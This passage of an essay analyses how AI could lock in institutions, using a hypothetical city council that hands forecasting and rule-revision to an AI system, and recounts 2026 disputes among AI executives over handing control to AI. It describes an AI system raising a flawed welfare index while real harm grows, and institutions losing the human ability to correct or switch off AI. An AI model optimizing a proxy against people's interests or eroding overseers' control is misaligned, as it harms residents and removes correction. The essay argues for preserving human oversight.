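Competition is a serious objection to the third condition. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked what would happen if several AI institutions with conflicting values fought each other, and suggested that natural selection would take over. MacAskill's partial answer, in his longer essay, is that each institution could keep what it had if technology made territory much easier to defend than to attack. Finnveden and colleagues add that competition would favour no particular values if aligned AI systems were equally good at gathering power whatever their final goals.

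But competition also makes drift harder to prevent. An institution that stops research to protect its goals will fall behind a neighbour that doesn't. It can safely stop only if it has no serious rivals or if defence is very easy. A country without either advantage would have to keep learning and accept some risk that its systems' goals would change.

Changing circumstances make the first condition harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose the founders order their AI system to ensure that a majority of residents decides every important question. A century later, some residents are digital minds that can copy themselves a thousand times overnight. The founders never considered whether each copy should get a vote. The stored mind can give an answer, but it will be making a new decision in the founders' name. Whoever built the interpreter then controls amendments, and the institution may change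 substantially while its text stays the same.

People may also choose not to bind themselves. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody might want an institution they couldn't later change. But they argue that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state will eventually enter one. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the society has a 63 per cent chance of entering one within 1,000 years. A society that saw the danger could lower the risk, though keeping it low forever would itself require a very stable institution.

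The fourth condition can be met without loyal robots or a world government. Berkovski's *Bureaucrats rule the world, not leaders* explains that the sociologist Max Weber thought a modern administration was almost indestructible because its trained officials had become indispensable. But some officials left government for universities and newspapers, where they could train people to criticize their successors. If no person understands how an AI-run tax office works, no former official will be able to explain it.

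Dependence is therefore the most likely of the four conditions to arise by accident, and it could arise well before AGI. It is also the one people would have the best chance of escaping, because they could accept a few bad years while they relearned the work, if nobody used force to stop them.

### How a good reform could meet them

Supporters of a good reform, and not only a dictator, could meet these conditions one at a time for sensible reasons. Suppose the council's AI forecasting system works very well, and a new party campaigns to abolish it. The council protects the system with a charter clause that only the system can recommend changing. To prevent corruption, it lets software pay contractors directly, with no official able to delay a payment. It closes the citizens' assembly because the assembly and the system keep giving the same advice. Then it dismisses the last human analysts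 because their forecasts haven't beaten the system's in years.

Each change may improve the city's decisions, but together they leave the council with nobody who can propose a change, refuse an order, offer a rival judgement or take over the work. A bad reform would have met more resistance, so the more successful a first reform is, the more carefully its supporters should watch for this loss.

A city's institutions can still be reversed from outside, because a national parliament or a court can overrule its charter. The danger of lock-in is much greater for a national government with AI-run police, and greatest for a world government. Higher authorities would also offer little protection if they all relied on the same forecasting system as the city.

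### Fixing an outcome or fixing a procedure

Locking in an outcome means permanently deciding a question, such as which religion a country will follow or how much the elite will receive each year, whereas locking in a procedure for revision means permanently fixing how people may change their decisions. For example, a constitution might let residents alter every law and office by majority vote but prevent anyone from abolishing the vote.

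Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good for an institution to resist all but a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. They point out that it could prevent revolutions and still let people vote to change it. This could protect future reform, because if a society has no permanent rules, anyone strong enough could impose their own.

A fixed voting procedure can still lock in the outcome, because a government that can choose the voters can hold honest elections forever and never lose one. MacAskill expects people to be able to design the preferences of AI systems, and perhaps eventually those of their children. He thinks the citizens of a future dictatorship would probably support it because their rulers had designed them to. Protecting the right to vote would therefore also require protecting how voters form their opinions.

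A procedure that keeps improving itself is a harder case. Suppose the council's AI system reviews its own rules every year and adopts whatever change most improves an index of residents' welfare. After 50 years, none of the original rules remain. In one sense nothing is locked in, and Barrett might call the arrangement highly progressive. But the system has used the same index to judge every change, and nobody can replace the index except through the system.

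The procedure is locked in if residents would choose a different index but can't, even if much else has changed. If they would choose the same index again, it has lasted on its merits. The definition in *AGI and Lock-in* is less useful here because it depends only on whether the range of likely futures has narrowed. Finnveden and colleagues admit that it doesn't distinguish a society that rashly makes a permanent decision from a thoughtful one that remains open to new arguments but is unlikely to change its mind.

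If the measure is wrong from the start, revisions that improve the score make matters worse. Suppose the index leaves out how much time residents spend with their families, and every revision raises the index by 2 points. The first revision also does 0.5 points of harm that the index misses, and each later revision does 0.5 points more harm than the one before.

| Revisions so far | Gain on the index | Harm the index misses | Real gain |
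|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 27.5 | −7.5 |

A review after three years would correctly find that the reform had helped. If the council made the arrangement permanent on that evidence, then from the eighth revision on, residents would be worse off than at the beginning, even as the index rose steadily. A less capable system might have run out of ways to raise the index before doing much harm.

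Futarchy has the same weakness if its measure of national welfare is wrong. People who don't rely on the measure have to be able to change it. To notice that it leaves something out, they also need other evidence about their lives, such as complaints, local newspapers and comparisons with cities that chose differently.

If careful moral reflection leads to much the same conclusions from almost any starting point, a self-improving procedure could eventually correct a bad measure by itself. Finnveden and colleagues allow for this, but note that it wouldn't help an institution that refused to reflect. A system rewarded only for raising the index would have no incentive to check whether the index was a good measure.

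### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Part of the background was an October lecture at Harvard by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. He said people hold this view because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He published a version of the lecture on 18 November and stated that the views were his own (Ball, *The Silent Consensus*, 2026).

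Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, gives an example of this attitude. An employee of a large AI company told her that rule by AI wasn't the outcome he preferred, but that after superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go".

Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also quoted Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

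Rival executives had been objecting to this idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He said he opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans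 (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it.

The executives state similar principles. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and that Altman had used the same words about a gradual handover of society's future. All of them also run businesses that sell AI to do more of people's work, and sounding protective of human control helps those businesses when the public is worried.

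The distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful but hard to maintain. Forecasting the effect of a bus lane is a task, but once the council has no other source of judgement and never rejects a forecast, the forecasting system is largely governing the city's transport, although nobody voted for that. Castro also reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. People who don't understand those systems can't govern them, even if they have the legal authority to do so.

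Arthur Sidney's abstract, posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026), calls gradual transfers of this sort "authority drift". Sidney argues that human control requires more than a person "in the loop". Someone must have the relevant information, the authority to act and a practical way to intervene, and must keep all three as systems and suppliers change. By this test, a councillor who signs every forecast but cannot question it has no control.

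### Keeping a reform reversible

Every way of keeping a reform reversible has a drawback, and some also make good reforms less secure. Barrett's view that an institution should stay stable while it solves a real problem applies here too. People train for jobs, sign contracts and collect data on the assumption that a good institution will still exist next year.

If an institution has an expiry date, its supporters must win a new vote at the end of each term to keep it. Suppose a good institution has a 90 per cent chance of renewal each time and a bad one has a 50 per cent chance. With five-year terms, the good one has a 59 per cent chance of lasting 30 years and the bad one has a 3 per cent chance. With ten-year terms, the figures are 81 and 25 per cent. Shorter terms remove more bad institutions but also more good ones. A reasonable compromise is to start with short terms and lengthen them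 as evidence accumulates, though the example of the flawed index shows why the terms should never become unlimited.

An expiry date also needs a fallback. If the city can't pay its staff without the AI system, the council will renew the system automatically. The law should specify what happens after expiry, and the city should sometimes practise it, perhaps by running one department without the system for a week. These exercises would cost money and delay some residents' permits.

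Delegating in stages lets people learn before they commit. The council could ask its system for advice on bus lanes, then let it set parking charges within limits, and consider anything larger only after a review. This takes longer, and success with parking charges may be little evidence of how the system would handle the charter. Each stage also makes the city somewhat dependent on the system, so reviewers should check whether the city could still take back the decisions it had delegated, as well as whether the results were good.

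OpenAI proposed a version of this for the whole industry on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin reports that they suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and that they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

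They argue for shared rules on the grounds that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It also wouldn't measure dependence, and a city could become unable to manage without a model that is far below any threshold.

The most direct answer to dependence on AI is to keep people able to do the work themselves. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how that ability could disappear. In its scenario, governments keep moving money and experts from long-term planning to the latest crisis, and they let AI make more decisions because people seem slow. Eventually people lack the skill to challenge those decisions, and rebuilding it always seems less urgent than something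 else. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if there are formal ways to contest decisions. These estimates come from the model's assumptions, not from observing governments, so they illustrate the process but don't predict its timing.

Sahoo recommends protected budgets for long-term institutions and a rule that people must deliberate on some important decisions themselves, even if AI would decide faster. The council could estimate what such protection is worth. Suppose a reserve team of analysts costs the city $40,000 a year and would save it $400,000 if the city had to replace its AI system. On those figures alone, the team is worth keeping only if the chance of needing it is above 10 per cent a year. But if rebuilding a panel from nothing also meant two years of bad decisions at $1 million a year, a chance of 1.7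 per cent would be enough. The team would need to practise on real decisions, and some of its decisions would be worse than the AI system's.

Several independent institutions would give people somewhere to turn if one failed. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, with many groups able to use the most advanced AI. Cities could use forecasting systems from different developers, since copies of one system would share its flaws. Keeping several institutions or systems duplicates work and loses some benefits of common standards. Among countries, it also gives more people access to dangerous technology, and rivals may skip safety checks to keep up. Someone very worried about AI-designed weapons could reasonably prefer fewer institutions with stronger outside supervision.

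That supervision needs a right of amendment that the institution can't remove. A court, a referendum or a national parliament could have the power to change the council's AI system without the system's recommendation. The outside body could use this power badly, for example by abolishing a good panel to please a property developer. Requiring two votes a year apart would guard against that while still allowing change, but would also keep a harmful system running for an extra year.

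A legal right is also of little use without the means to exercise it. The outside body would need its own experts, access to the city's records and physical control over whatever keeps the system running. If judges relied on the same AI system to explain the case, they might never learn of a reason to switch it off, even with full authority to do so.
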